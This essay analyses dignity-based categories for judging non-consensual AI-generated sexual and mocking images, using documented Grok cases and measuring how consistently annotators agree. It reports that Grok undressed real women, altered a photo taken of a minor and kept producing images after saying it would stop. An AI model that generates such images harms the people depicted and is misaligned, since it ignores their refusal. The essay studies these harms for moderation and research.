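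Some philosophers deny that consent rules out mere use. Nancy Davis imagines a mother who can't afford good schools for her children, and a rich man who will pay for them if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and nobody threatens her, yet many people would say that he merely uses her. Suppose he asked instead for twenty sexual images of her and she approved each one beforehand. If the bargain still seems wrong, the most natural objection is that he exploited her poverty, and that objection would apply equally if he had underpaid her to clean his house.

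Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin doubted women's consent to any sexual use by men, including in pornography, while the sexes are unequal. MacKinnon called money "the medium of force" in pornography. Their objection concerns what counts as consent, so it would make the consent test much stricter without replacing it.

Kant gives the most consistent support for letting a finding of instrumentalisation override consent. He thought that sexual desire outside monogamous marriage makes the loved person an object, which the lover throws away afterwards like a lemon he has sucked dry. He blamed prostitutes for sacrificing their own humanity by agreeing to be used in this way. A reader who condemns a performer's licensed images on Kant's authority would presumably also have to condemn sex between unmarried couples, which few people now want to do.

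Parfit shows that a very literal reading of "merely" doesn't help either. On that reading, a man merely uses a woman if he regards her as a tool and would treat her in whatever way suited him best. A gangster who thinks of a barista that way merely uses her when he buys a coffee, but if he pays and leaves he has done nothing wrong. Similarly, a subscriber who buys licensed images and never thinks about the performer may have a bad attitude, but that is no reason to take the images down.

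The category can help explain why consent matters. Consent turns the use of a person as a tool into cooperation between two people who both have plans. In Kaufmann's example, a taxi driver has no wish to go where his passenger is going, but because she pays and the terms are clear, he can choose the trip as a means to his own ends.

Kaufmann thinks this depends on the driver's status as someone who sets and pursues his own ends, not just on the value of his ability to do so. If the ability were only valuable, someone could make up for overriding it in one person by promoting it in others. A website that sold nudified pictures of one woman and spent the profits on scholarships for a hundred others might then be justified. Most people would say she has a complaint however good the scholarships are, and the idea of status explains why.

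The explanation also applies to images that aren't sexual. An advertiser who generates a video of a minister praising a trading scheme uses him merely to make money. A satirist who generates a picture of him drowning in paperwork wants to criticise him, so the satirist doesn't use him at all and needs no permission on that ground. But someone who publishes a naked picture of the minister to ruin him doesn't use him either, so the category can't distinguish fair satire from cruelty. It works better when someone puts a colleague's face on a dancing elf to get a laugh. The joker does use the colleague, but may be justified in believing that he agrees if they have played such jokes on each other for years.

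This explains the consent test only for makers who use the person depicted. It doesn't explain why the former partner needed the woman's consent, or why the man who kept his picture hidden needed consent. Kirkpatrick's claim that people have authority over their own image covers both cases, but it applies whether or not the maker uses the person depicted.

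## Sorting documented cases into the four categories

None of the four categories covers everyone who makes an image without the required consent, and most generated images fall under more than one category. Sorting real cases therefore requires a way to choose between categories that apply to the same image.

### Where the categories overlap

In European human rights law, degradation and humiliation overlap by definition, because judges decide whether treatment is degrading partly by asking whether it could humiliate. Degradation also overlaps with instrumentalisation and machine-like dehumanisation, which both concern treating people as things. In *Tyrer*, a case about the corporal punishment of a boy, the European Court of Human Rights objected that he "was treated as an object in the power of the authorities". Someone who knew only that phrase might put the case under either of those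 categories.

Two chapters of the volume by Kaufmann and colleagues classify much the same act differently. Elaine Webster discusses the forced shaving of the prisoner Todor Yankov's head as degradation. Sophie Oliver treats the shaving of prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp as dehumanisation, quoting the survivor Heinz Wollmann, who said that "they took away our personality". Both classifications seem right, because Yankov's warders were punishing one man for insulting them, whereas the shaving at Sachsenhausen began months or years of starvation and forced labour. The right category therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the act. For an image, these include who saw it, what people wrote beside it, and what had happened between the maker and the person depicted.

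Machine-like dehumanisation and instrumentalisation are probably the hardest pair to separate, because a website that sells hundreds of nudified pictures may well both present women as things and use them for profit.

Manfred Nowak, who interviewed many victims as the United Nations' special rapporteur on torture, suggests in the volume's foreword that victims of slavery, torture, rape and trafficking share an experience of absolute powerlessness, which makes them feel they have lost their dignity. If he is right, the four categories describe different ways of making someone powerless. That would explain why they occur together but would not help sort cases into them. Also, few people depicted in fakes are powerless in the way a prisoner is.

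Overlapping terms can still separate some cases. The European Court called Yankov's treatment degrading, the treatment in *Bilgin v. Turkey* (2000) inhuman, and the interrogation techniques used in Northern Ireland both inhuman and degrading.

### A sorting procedure

The procedure below is a new proposal. It comes neither from the 2011 volume nor from any court, and nobody has tested it on a large set of images. It begins with whether the person depicted agreed to the making and sharing of the image, and then asks one question for each category:

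- Does the image, once somebody besides its maker has seen it, give the person depicted a sound reason to think their self-respect injured? (humiliation)
- Does it lower them beneath the rank that everyone shares, for example by marking or punishing them? (degradation)
- Does it liken them to an animal or a thing, or present them as someone who doesn't count? (dehumanisation)
- Did the maker or publisher use them for an end other than pleasing or hurting them, without good reason to think they agreed? (instrumentalisation)

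An image gets the label of every category whose question is answered "yes". To find the primary category, the reviewer imagines changing the facts one at a time and asks which change would remove most of the wrong.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to make similar choices in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* because they sorted 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI using only one code for the harm to the individual child. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a loss of freedom, not physical harm, because the police detained the student without causing injury.

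In most cases, the wrong would largely disappear if the person depicted had agreed, so consent would almost always be the answer to this thought experiment. The sorter therefore has to hold the lack of consent fixed and vary only the other facts. Stipulating this means conceding that consent usually explains more than any of the four categories.

Some cases involve two facts, each bad enough that removing either one would leave most of the wrong in place. Such a case has two primary categories. In other cases, the fact that matters most is a lie, a threat or a betrayal, which belongs to none of the four. The sorter should then leave the primary category blank, because always filling it in would hide the cases that the scheme doesn't fit.

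The procedure also requires more information than the consent test does. KQED describes a man who posted a shirtless photo of himself on X and found two altered versions the next day. He reported both, which establishes that he did not consent, but nobody can sort the images without knowing what they show.

In the cases below, the consent test used for comparison applies only to sexualised images, including bikini edits. The four categories change the verdict if an image is wrong under them but acceptable under the consent test, or the reverse. They change only the description if the verdict stays the same but they identify a wrong other than the lack of consent. They add nothing if the consent test, or a familiar wrong outside the four categories, explains the case at least as well.

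### Classmates and strangers

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudification app on ordinary photographs of female classmates and shared the results in messaging groups. This clearly fails the consent test. Humiliation and degradation apply, as does instrumentalisation if the makers wanted amusement or arousal.

Humiliation is the best primary category, though the choice is close. The images went to people the girls saw every day, and if nobody had shared them, the girls would not have had to face classmates who had seen them. But a sexual image of a child is a serious wrong even if nobody else sees it, so the strongest alternative is instrumentalisation, on the view that the makers used the girls sexually. Jiao and colleagues give some support to humiliation by coding the case under dignity and social identity instead of psychological harm,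 because the harm consists in how others see the girls depicted. But their code doesn't distinguish between the four categories.

An anonymous woman's complaint against xAI concerns a milder image. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and woke the next day to find that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture and posted it on X. She said she was worried that her employer or co-workers would see it. This image also fails the consent test, and humiliation is again the best primary category because the picture appeared in public under circumstances she could not control.

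Another woman whom Grok had digitally undressed told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype", as Dawn reported in *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026). Her description has some support in theory, because being reduced to a stereotype is close to losing what Herbert Kelman called identity. But a bikini edit does not liken her to an animal or a thing. A person can therefore feel dehumanised by an image that belongs in another category, much as someone can feel humiliated without a sound reason.

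The strongest rival reading of the bikini picture is that lack of consent fully explains what is wrong with it, since the same picture would be unremarkable if the woman had posted it herself. The News Minute's *Grok, ‘bikini’ prompts, and the casual dehumanisation of women*, despite its title, mainly describes humiliation. It argues that users make these images for fun because they know the women did not agree, and that they enjoy the domination. If so, the lack of consent is part of what the onlookers enjoy, and it is artificial to hold it fixed while varying the rest. Still, the category of humiliation distinguishes a man who enjoys overriding a woman's wishes in front of others from one who never thought about them, which the consent test cannot do.

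The primary category can also depend on whose conduct one is judging. Ding and colleagues note that X limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. A subscriber who asks for a bikini edit to embarrass a woman humiliates her. The company has no interest in embarrassing her in particular, but if it keeps earning money from such requests when it can foresee the result, its wrong looks more like instrumentalisation.

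### One lawsuit and several images

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in January 2026. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, she says in the suit that Grok's images of her caused humiliation and emotional distress. She also says the images continued, and the suit describes several images of different kinds.

Ashley St. Clair's refusal was unusually clear. The Independent reported that after finding an altered picture of herself and two friends in bikinis, she replied publicly to Grok that she "did not consent to being undressed". TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* reports that, according to her side, Grok confirmed it would not alter her images without explicit consent, but users could still make more altered images of her.

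The company relies on a different agreement, X's terms of service, which require users to bring disputes in Texas. xAI has sued her there for breaking them, as Law360 reported in *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. St. Clair answers that the terms don't apply because she is suing over images other people made of her, not her own use of the platform. In July 2026, a judge in New York refused to halt the transfer of her case to Texas, according to Mealey's, in *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). These disputes are about where the case should be heard, not whether her account of the images is true, so the claims sorted below are allegations.

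St. Clair, who is Jewish, alleges that Grok put her in a string bikini covered with swastikas, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*. The swastikas matter more than the exposed skin, because most of the wrong would remain if they were on a winter coat instead. Her being Jewish also matters. On a woman who isn't Jewish, the same bikini would mainly suggest that she was a Nazi, which is closer to defamation. A moderator who knew nothing about her could easily misjudge the image.

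Degradation is the best primary category for the swastika image. It marks a Jewish woman with the emblem of a regime that ranked Jews beneath everyone else, and she says that the more she spoke out, the more people targeted her with such images. Yankov's shaved head was similarly a visible mark that followed his criticism of the prison. Dehumanisation is also a strong candidate, because the Nazis denied that Jews were fully human as well as ranking them low. But the image shows her wearing the symbol as if by choice, and the mockery depends on viewers seeing her as a Jewish woman who betrays her own people, which an animal or a thing could not do. If the user had added a caption comparing Jews to vermin, dehumanisation would be the better category.

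People Daily's *Elon Musk's baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok* reports that the filing also says Grok added a tattoo to St. Clair's body calling her Musk's whore. This is primarily humiliation, because the tattoo is meant to shame her in front of people who know about her relationship with Musk and would mean little to anyone else. Degradation is the strongest alternative, since the tattoo marks her as a man's property. Under either category, the tattoo adds a wrong that the picture would not otherwise involve.

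St. Clair told Nolan that users were also producing images of her being burned. Such images need not be sexual, so the consent test for sexualised images may not cover them. Dehumanisation seems to apply, because the images present a real woman's violent death as entertainment, which puts her outside what Kelman called community.

However, protesters also burn effigies of politicians because they hold them responsible for what they do, which is a way of treating them as people. St. Clair's case differs because hostile strangers had already been making other images of her, so she had reason to fear what one of them might do. That makes these images resemble threats. The word "threat" explains this at least as well as any of the four categories, and a person can have reason to fear an image that does not humiliate her.

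### Religious dress

During the first wave of Grok edits, users also asked for changes that need not expose much skin. Tenbarge reports in WIRED (*Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris*) that many asked Grok to put a hijab, a sari or a nun's habit on a woman, or to take one off.

If Grok removes a woman's hijab in an image but leaves her otherwise fully dressed, the result may pass a consent test for sexualised images, because most people don't consider uncovered hair sexual. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study. They let annotators judge whether an image was intimate, and they say this may have limited their coverage of forms of intimacy specific to a culture or context.

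Considering humiliation changes how we judge the image in which Grok removed a woman's hijab, as it would for the woman whose friend posted a bareheaded picture of her in their mosque's group. Almost nobody would object if Grok had removed a sun hat, so the wrong comes from what the hijab means to the woman who wears it. Degradation is the strongest alternative category, and it fits better if users remove hijabs to treat Muslim women as inferior. In that case, other women who wear the hijab would also have grounds for complaint.

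Images that add religious dress are harder to sort. A nun's habit added to a friend's holiday photo may wrong nobody. Putting a hijab on a politician to suggest that she is too friendly to Muslims insults her, but the insult works only if viewers think there is something wrong with being Muslim. Muslims have the stronger complaint. The four questions all concern the person depicted, so they can miss an image that mainly wrongs people it doesn't depict.

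### Politicians

Ding and colleagues recount that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress on eleven websites. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, although most members of Congress are men. All the images presumably fail the consent test. They may humiliate and degrade the women, and the sites use the women's faces to attract visitors.

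Instrumentalisation fits these sites better than humiliation as the primary category, because the more important fact seems to be that strangers supplied other strangers with sexual performances the women never gave. If the 25 women had been nurses instead of politicians, each would have much the same complaint about the images. Instrumentalisation also applies equally to the one man. Humiliation is the strongest alternative, because sexual images can make women look unfit for office, and it is particularly relevant to the claim that these images discourage other women from running. If someone sent them to a woman's voters during a campaign, humiliation would become the primary category.

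Donald Trump was the third most frequent named target in the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues counted as NSII. In one of them, a user asked Grok to put him in a revealing bunny costume. The image fails a consent test for sexualised images just as a bikini edit of a private woman does.

Probably none of the four categories applies to this image. The user may have lowered Trump's social position a little, but Margalit would call that an insult rather than humiliation, and a president can hardly claim that a joke costume shows his loss of basic control. The image doesn't seem to degrade him either, because satire of powerful people tends to bring them down to everybody else's level, whereas degradation puts someone below it. The rabbit ears don't dehumanise him, because they are part of the costume and don't compare him to an animal. If the user wanted to mock him, instrumentalisation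 doesn't apply, because the aim was something bad for him. If the user only wanted attention, it might apply, but it would also apply to cartoonists who draw presidents for money.

On this reading, the image is acceptable under the four categories but not under the consent test. The strongest objection is that it is humiliating. The joke may depend on the idea that it is shameful for a man to look like a woman in a revealing costume, and most people would object to the same edit of a woman in Congress. One reply is that images of women politicians add to a familiar way of presenting women as unfit for authority, and that this image doesn't do so for men. But if everyone has equal dignity, Trump's power cannot be a reason to protect him less. A better argument for accepting the image is that it is a costume joke about a public figure. A fabricated sex scene would still humiliate him, and instrumentalisation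 would apply if the user wanted arousal instead of a laugh. Reasonable people are most likely to reject the result in this case out of the ten.

### A private image and a false voice

Another plaintiff suing xAI under a pseudonym learned in February 2026 that her father had been arrested on charges related to child sexual abuse material. According to court records cited by KQED, she alleges that he used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor so that they suggested sexual contact with him. Nobody had shared these images on X, although the charges against him include distribution.

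The images fail the consent test whether or not anyone saw them. Instrumentalisation applies because the father used his daughter's likeness for his own ends. Humiliation applied at the latest when others found the images and she learned of them, even though he never posted them. But neither category identifies what makes the case so serious, which is mainly that he was her father and that the pictures showed a child. The wrong would still be grave, but much less so, if a stranger had made the pictures or if they had shown an adult. "Abuse" and "betrayal" describe these facts better, so the case has no primary category among the four.

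According to St. Clair's suit, users altered a fully clothed photograph of her, taken when she was 14, to show her in a bikini. She is now an adult and refused, but even if she had approved the image, most people would still think it wrong to make sexualised pictures of a 14-year-old. Consent therefore doesn't fully explain such cases, and the four categories don't do much better, since the adult would have agreed to the humiliation and the use.

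The last case is the students' deepfake of their principal shouting racist slurs, which Goodyear mentions. The consent test for sexualised images doesn't cover it. Humiliation might apply, because the principal appears without control of his own words in front of people he works with. But if every viewer had known the recording was false, most of the wrong would have disappeared, although he might still have had to talk about it. By contrast, a label reading "fake" would do very little to lessen the wrong to the woman in the swastika bikini. The main wrong to the principal is that the recording deceives people about him, and "defamation" describes that better than any of the four categories.

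### The count

| Case | Consent test for sexualised images | Labels | Primary category | Strongest rival reading | Effect of the categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolgirls in Almendralejo | Fails | Humiliation, degradation, possibly instrumentalisation | Humiliation | Instrumentalisation | Description only |
| Clothed woman put in a bikini | Fails | Humiliation; instrumentalisation by the company | Humiliation | Consent explains everything | Description only |
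| St. Clair: swastika bikini | Fails | Degradation, humiliation | Degradation | Dehumanisation | Description only |
| St. Clair: tattooed slogan | Fails | Humiliation, degradation | Humiliation | Degradation | Description only |
| St. Clair: shown being burned | May not apply | Possibly dehumanisation | None (threat) | Dehumanisation | Nothing added |
| Hijab removed | May not apply | Humiliation, possibly degradation | Humiliation | Degradation | Verdict changed: condemned |
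| Members of Congress | Fails | Instrumentalisation, humiliation, degradation | Instrumentalisation | Humiliation | Description only |
| Trump in a bunny costume | Fails | None, if a joke | None | Humiliation | Verdict changed: cleared |
| Father's altered pictures of his daughter | Fails | Instrumentalisation, later humiliation | None (abuse, betrayal) | Instrumentalisation | Nothing added |
| Principal shouting slurs | Does not apply | Possibly humiliation | None (defamation) | Humiliation | Nothing added |

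Applying the categories changed the verdict in two of the ten cases, changed only the description in five, and added nothing in three. Dehumanisation was not the primary category in any of them, although one of the women chose that word for herself.

These proportions are not a reliable estimate for generated images in general. Three of the ten rows come from one lawsuit, and most of the others became public because somebody complained or investigated. None of the cases is a piece of text. A consent test that covered every altered image would reject the edit that removed a hijab, without using the categories. The count would then be one changed verdict, six changed descriptions and three cases where the categories added nothing, but the test would also reject the edit that removed a sun hat.

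No case involves a person who clearly agreed, so the count can't show whether the categories should ever be used to condemn an image that its subject wanted. The closest evidence comes from Fontana and colleagues, who found 57 conversations in which users asked for sexualised images of people they presented as themselves. The researchers could not check whether these users were telling the truth.

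## Whether annotators can apply the categories consistently

Someone else might well have filled in the table of documented cases differently. If careful people looking at the same image usually disagree about whether it humiliates or degrades the woman it shows, a moderator's label depends more on the moderator than on the image.

### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two people give the same answer overstates how far they agree, because people who answer at random also match some of the time. Researchers therefore use a coefficient called kappa, which takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

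kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, which depends on how often they use each label. In *MISO-BR* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of 816 texts in Brazilian Portuguese was misogynistic. They agreed 89.46% of the time, and expected chance agreement was 50.29%, so kappa was (89.46 − 50.29) / (100 − 50.29), or about 0.79.

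Two tasks with nearly the same raw agreement can have quite different kappas. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) reports that two trained annotators agreed on 93.6% of texts when judging relevance to sexuality (kappa 0.871) and on 93.4% when judging relevance to skin tone (kappa 0.725). On the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, whose cutoffs are only a convention, the first kappa is "almost perfect" (0.81 and up) and the second is "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80).

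Consistency is hardest to assess for rare labels, because annotators can agree on almost every item and still have a low kappa. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators looking for scams agreed on more than 97% of posts, but kappa was lower than this suggests because scams were so rare. Dehumanisation could have the same problem, since it was not the primary category in any of the ten documented cases. If two people each call five images in a hundred dehumanising, and only two of those images are the same, they agree on 94 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is 0.37.

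### Grok's images on X

The best evidence on how consistently people judge generated sexual images comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts created for the study to load Grok's page of public replies at random times of day. X had refused them research access, and they accept that this method probably broke the platform's rules. They collected just over two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, but some images had since disappeared, so they analysed 50,041.

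Qwen3.5, an open-source model that processes text and images, flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for NSII and Grok seemed to have complied. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 requests from users who presented themselves as the person pictured leaves 1,469, or 2.94%. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits and peaked slightly above 6%.

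These rates describe Grok after X had limited public image generation to paying subscribers and announced technical restrictions on editing real people into revealing clothes. They do not cover the weeks before, when the abuse attracted the most attention, or measure how many X users do this. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

To check the model, three of the researchers separately judged 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. Kappa was 0.725 for whether the user had requested NSII and 0.736 for whether Grok had complied, both "substantial" on the usual scale. If users did request NSII in about half of the sample, a kappa of 0.725 means that any two of the researchers agreed roughly 86% of the time.

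That sample was much easier than a moderator's real workload. *MISO-BR* warns against comparing kappas from collections with different proportions of positive cases, and the Delft sample contained far more NSII than Grok's ordinary output. About 3% of all the image conversations are NSII, so two people labelling them would agree 94% of the time by chance, and would have to agree on more than 98% to reach the same kappa.

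The confirmed total also depends on one person's judgment. Fontana and colleagues had a single annotator review the 2,643 conversations the model had flagged, to expose fewer people to disturbing material. They point out that agreement among three people on 200 conversations does not show that any one of them can stand in for the others. The single annotator rejected 42% of the flagged conversations, so a slightly stricter or more lenient one could have changed the total noticeably.

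The three researchers sometimes disagreed because of gaps in the evidence, such as when a picture was missing from the conversation, or when they could not tell whether it showed a real person or whether the original and the edited picture showed the same person. They also disagreed about whether an image was intimate and whether an edit had made it more so. These are judgments about content, and the four dignity categories require more judgment of that kind.

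Two annotators also checked Qwen3.5's descriptions of the people depicted. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a person looked feminine or masculine (0.913) and fairly well on how many people each user had targeted (0.661). They agreed 90.6% of the time on whether the model had named the person correctly, but kappa was only 0.530 because almost all the names were right, which put chance agreement at about 80%.

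The annotators agreed least on public role, where kappa was 0.441. The choices included politician, celebrity, content creator, adult content creator and private individual, and the annotators most often disagreed about whether a person was a private individual or some kind of creator. The model's answers matched the annotators' final decisions only 52% of the time. So the finding that private individuals made up 22.7% of the people targeted is quite uncertain, and the researchers think the true share may be higher.

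This low figure is a problem for the dignity categories, which often depend on a person's role, as with the president in the bunny costume. Role is also one of the easier facts to establish because a web search will often settle it, while a search won't reveal why a stranger wanted the picture.

### Consent as a guess

Fontana and colleagues could not observe consent in any of the 1,526 cases. They could not contact the people in the pictures or find out who was behind an account, so one annotator went by the wording of the request. The annotator counted a request as first-person and possibly consensual if users described the picture as one of themselves, and as third-person and probably non-consensual if they described it as one of somebody else.

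Both guesses can be wrong. A man can upload his former partner's photograph and write as though he were her, and a woman can ask for a picture of a friend who has agreed to it. Only one person sorted the requests this way, so there is no kappa for the sorting. The 0.73 measures agreement on whether a request was for sexualised imagery of a real person, not on whether that person had refused.

This weakens one of the main arguments for using consent alone, which is that whether somebody agreed is a question of fact. It is, but moderators usually can't tell from what they see. If the person depicted complains, that is about the best evidence a moderator can get. Until then the moderator is guessing, though the guess is probably right in most cases.

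To find out what users had asked for, the researchers gave summaries of the 1,526 conversations to LLooM, a method in which a language model groups similar texts, names what each group has in common and scores every text against those names. The researchers dropped one of the twelve resulting concepts, "Non-Consensual/Forced Change", because it was too broad and mostly restated what all the conversations had in common.

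The 1,526 conversations were selected because they appeared to lack consent, so consent cannot be used to tell them apart. Kappa has a similar problem when every annotator gives every image the same label, because observed agreement and chance agreement are then both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Consent is still a useful test across all 50,041 conversations, where it separates roughly 3% from the rest, but distinguishing among the selected cases requires other features.

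### What users asked for

LLooM's remaining eleven concepts describe what users wanted done to the picture. Three quarters of the conversations involved two or more of them, so the shares overlap and can't be added up. The paper prints the same shares under a looser and a stricter scoring rule. Their total fits the stricter rule, so the shares under the looser one are probably a little higher, at about 66% instead of 60.4% for the most common request. The table lists seven of the eleven concepts, with the dignity category each might suggest and the fact that would decide whether that category applies.

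| Request | Share of the 1,526 cases | What it might suggest | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% | Instrumentalisation or humiliation | Whether the user wanted arousal or ridicule |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% | Degradation, if the outfit marks low rank | Why the user chose that outfit for that person |
| Clothing removed or more nudity | 42.2% | Instrumentalisation, humiliation or degradation | Who saw the picture, and whether it was a punishment |
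| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% | Humiliation, if the addition mocks the person | What the addition means to the person depicted |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% | Degradation, if the posture is servile | Whether the posture is servile or only sexual |
| Larger or altered body parts | 10.3% | Dehumanisation, if only the body part matters | How the user and the viewers talk about the person |
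| An altered face or expression | 5.1% | Humiliation, if the face is grotesque | Whether viewers laugh at the person |

The other four concepts are a particular costume (28.4%), a different or more transparent material (14.7%), a changed cut (9.9%) and swimwear (5.2%). They add little, because each is a more specific way to dress somebody for a sexual picture.

The same row can contain images that belong in different categories. A request to put a schoolteacher in the president's bunny costume would also count as a request for a sexualised outfit, but her picture may reach her pupils' parents. The researchers had told LLooM to concentrate on the type of request, not the target. That was sensible for a study of editing techniques, but it removed the facts that a dignity category depends on.

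The list still supports some inferences. Clothing and exposure dominate it, which fits instrumentalisation for sexual purposes better than a wish to mark or punish the person, though a user who wants to shame a woman may ask for the same edit. None of the eleven concepts consists of turning a person into an animal, which is consistent with the rarity of dehumanisation among the documented cases. This is weak evidence, however, because the study counted only intimate images and so would have excluded a racist picture of a footballer as an ape.

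Language models found LLooM's concepts and scored the conversations. The results stayed stable when the researchers varied the scoring rule and resampled the data. This shows that the method gives much the same answer when it is repeated, but not that two people would assign the concepts alike.

### Labels for attacks on dignity

Annotators in the Delft study did not have to decide whether an image violated anyone's dignity. People have made that judgment about text, most extensively in the corpus described in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022). It consists of 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network known for its extremist users. At least three annotators judged each post, and one of their labels was "Assault on Human Dignity".

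*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* reproduces the coding rules, under which a post counts as an assault on human dignity if it asserts or implies that a group is inferior in intelligence, genetics or some other human quality. A post also counts if it degrades a group by comparing it to something subhuman or by using a slur in a way meant to hurt. Stereotypes and historical references count only if the annotator can be confident of the writer's intent. Claims about the rights of certain groups, such as a demand that immigrants go back to their own countries, also count.

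In the terms used for images, the label covers both degradation (claims of inferiority) and dehumanisation (comparisons with vermin), so even perfect agreement on it would not show that annotators can tell the two apart. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) summarises the corpus's definition of hate speech as language that dehumanises, attacks human dignity, derogates, incites violence or supports hateful ideology. This list makes dehumanising and attacking dignity look separate, although the coding rules place one inside the other.

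Agreement on the corpus was low. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, as with kappa. This figure is for whether a post was hate speech, and agreement on the narrower label of assaulting human dignity could be higher or lower. The result is more worrying because the 18 annotators were following a shared definition, not giving personal opinions. They did very unequal amounts of work, labelling an average of about 4,800 posts each with a standard deviation of about 3,200.

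Written definitions may be part of the problem. The systematisation paper covers how to turn a broad concept into rules that an annotator can apply. Researchers rewrote the Gab rules as a structured specification and had two AI-based methods write their own specifications of hateful rhetoric. An expert on hateful content then scored all three from 1 to 5 for clarity, ease of application and how finely they distinguished cases. The version based on the Gab rules got 1 on every measure. The AI-written versions also got 1 for clarity, but 2 and 3 on the other measures.

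These complaints came from one expert, who was also a co-author, and the researchers caution that they may have lost something in rewriting the Gab rules. The complaints are still useful to anyone who drafts rules about images. Some definitions were circular, and others listed examples without saying what they had in common. One specification listed the inferior traits that hateful writers attribute to people, such as low intelligence and criminality, but left out physical and aesthetic inferiority. An annotator would not know what to do with a post that called a group ugly. That would be a serious gap in rules for pictures of people's bodies.

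Rules that are easy to apply can also miss the concept they are meant to capture. The experts found this with definitions based on matching particular words. Annotators would probably reach an excellent kappa with a rule that an image dehumanises whenever it gives a person animal features, but they would wrongly label the drawing of the minister as a fox dehumanising.

High agreement can coexist with a bad definition. The researchers had two language models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label Gab posts according to each specification. The models reached respectable kappas of between 0.59 and 0.68, even though the expert had given the specifications the lowest possible score for clarity. The models may share tendencies that lead them to fill gaps in the specifications in the same way, and a human moderator might fill them differently.

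The same paper also found that three specifications of the same concept sorted posts rather differently. Knowing a post's label under one specification removed between 34.5% and 50.5% of the uncertainty about its label under another. Two groups of moderators who wrote their own definitions of degradation would probably also sort posts differently.

Annotators sometimes agree more on narrow distinctions than on broad ones. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, kappa was 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, and averaged 0.67 across languages for sorting the hateful ones into violent and non-violent. Annotators can often see whether a post mentions violence, while the line between offensive and hateful depends on how bad they think the post is. By analogy, reviewers would probably agree more about whether a picture likens somebody to an animal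 than about whether it gives that person a sound reason to feel humiliated.

### Dignity and respect

Training annotators to recognise four kinds of dignity violation would be hard if ordinary people didn't distinguish such violations from other wrongs. Psychologists in Australia tested whether people make this distinction. They asked 71 people in Britain to read 44 short descriptions of offensive behaviour, such as a supervisor imitating the gait of a woman who walked with two canes. Participants rated each offence on a scale from 1 (much more about respect) to 6 (much more about dignity). They did this three times, once with no mention of the victim's feelings, once when told that the victim felt humiliated, ashamed or something similar, and once when told that the victim felt angry.

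On a six-point scale, people's average rating moved from 3.45 to 3.67, towards dignity, when they learned that the victim felt humiliated. It barely changed, to 3.39, when they learned that the victim was angry. The pattern was the same in a follow-up with separate scales for dignity and respect. People seem to connect dignity with humiliation rather than with bad treatment in general. But the shift was small, and all three averages were close to the middle of the scale, so most offences did not strike people as clearly about dignity or clearly about respect.

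Two other features raised the ratings more. Offences about physical appearance scored about 0.6 points higher than offences about the victim's behaviour, and a disability or similar vulnerability added about half a point. Both results suggest that people would readily use the word "dignity" for generated sexual images, which are almost always about how somebody looks. Mockery made no clear difference, although the psychologists had expected it to.

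The experiment fits Margalit's definition of humiliation less well. He holds that a person can be humiliated without feeling it, whereas these participants relied on what the victim felt. An annotator who judged as they did would hesitate to call an image humiliating if the woman had never seen it, and would give too much weight to distress that had no sound reason, such as that of a racist patient, mentioned by the psychologists, who feels humiliated when a doctor from a minority treats him. The psychologists did not test cases like the old man with the washcloth, who felt nothing, or ask anyone to distinguish humiliation from degradation, dehumanisation or instrumentalisation.

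### A fair test

No published study appears to have asked people to sort generated images, or descriptions of them, into the four categories and measured how much they agreed. Such a test could use written descriptions instead of the images, which would spare the annotators and the people depicted. The descriptions could also include facts missing from the Delft data: who made the image, what the maker wanted, who saw it and what anyone wrote beside it.

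The descriptions should come in versions that differ in one fact. For example, a nude of a colleague might go to her team in one version and to a forum of strangers in another, or the maker's motive might change from money to revenge. If the categories work as defined, annotators should change their labels when, and only when, the relevant fact changes. Some versions should say that the person agreed, and some should describe text instead of pictures, because the documented cases include no examples of either.

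Annotators would need a written guide and some training. The *MISO-BR* guide is a reasonable model, with worked examples, counter-examples and a flowchart, and all three of its annotators had an orientation session before they started. The annotators should not be the people who wrote the definitions, because the writers will remember what they meant. Some should know what a headscarf or a swastika means to the people such images target, because several of the hardest cases depend on it. Having annotators judge some descriptions again a few weeks later would show whether each one is consistent over time.

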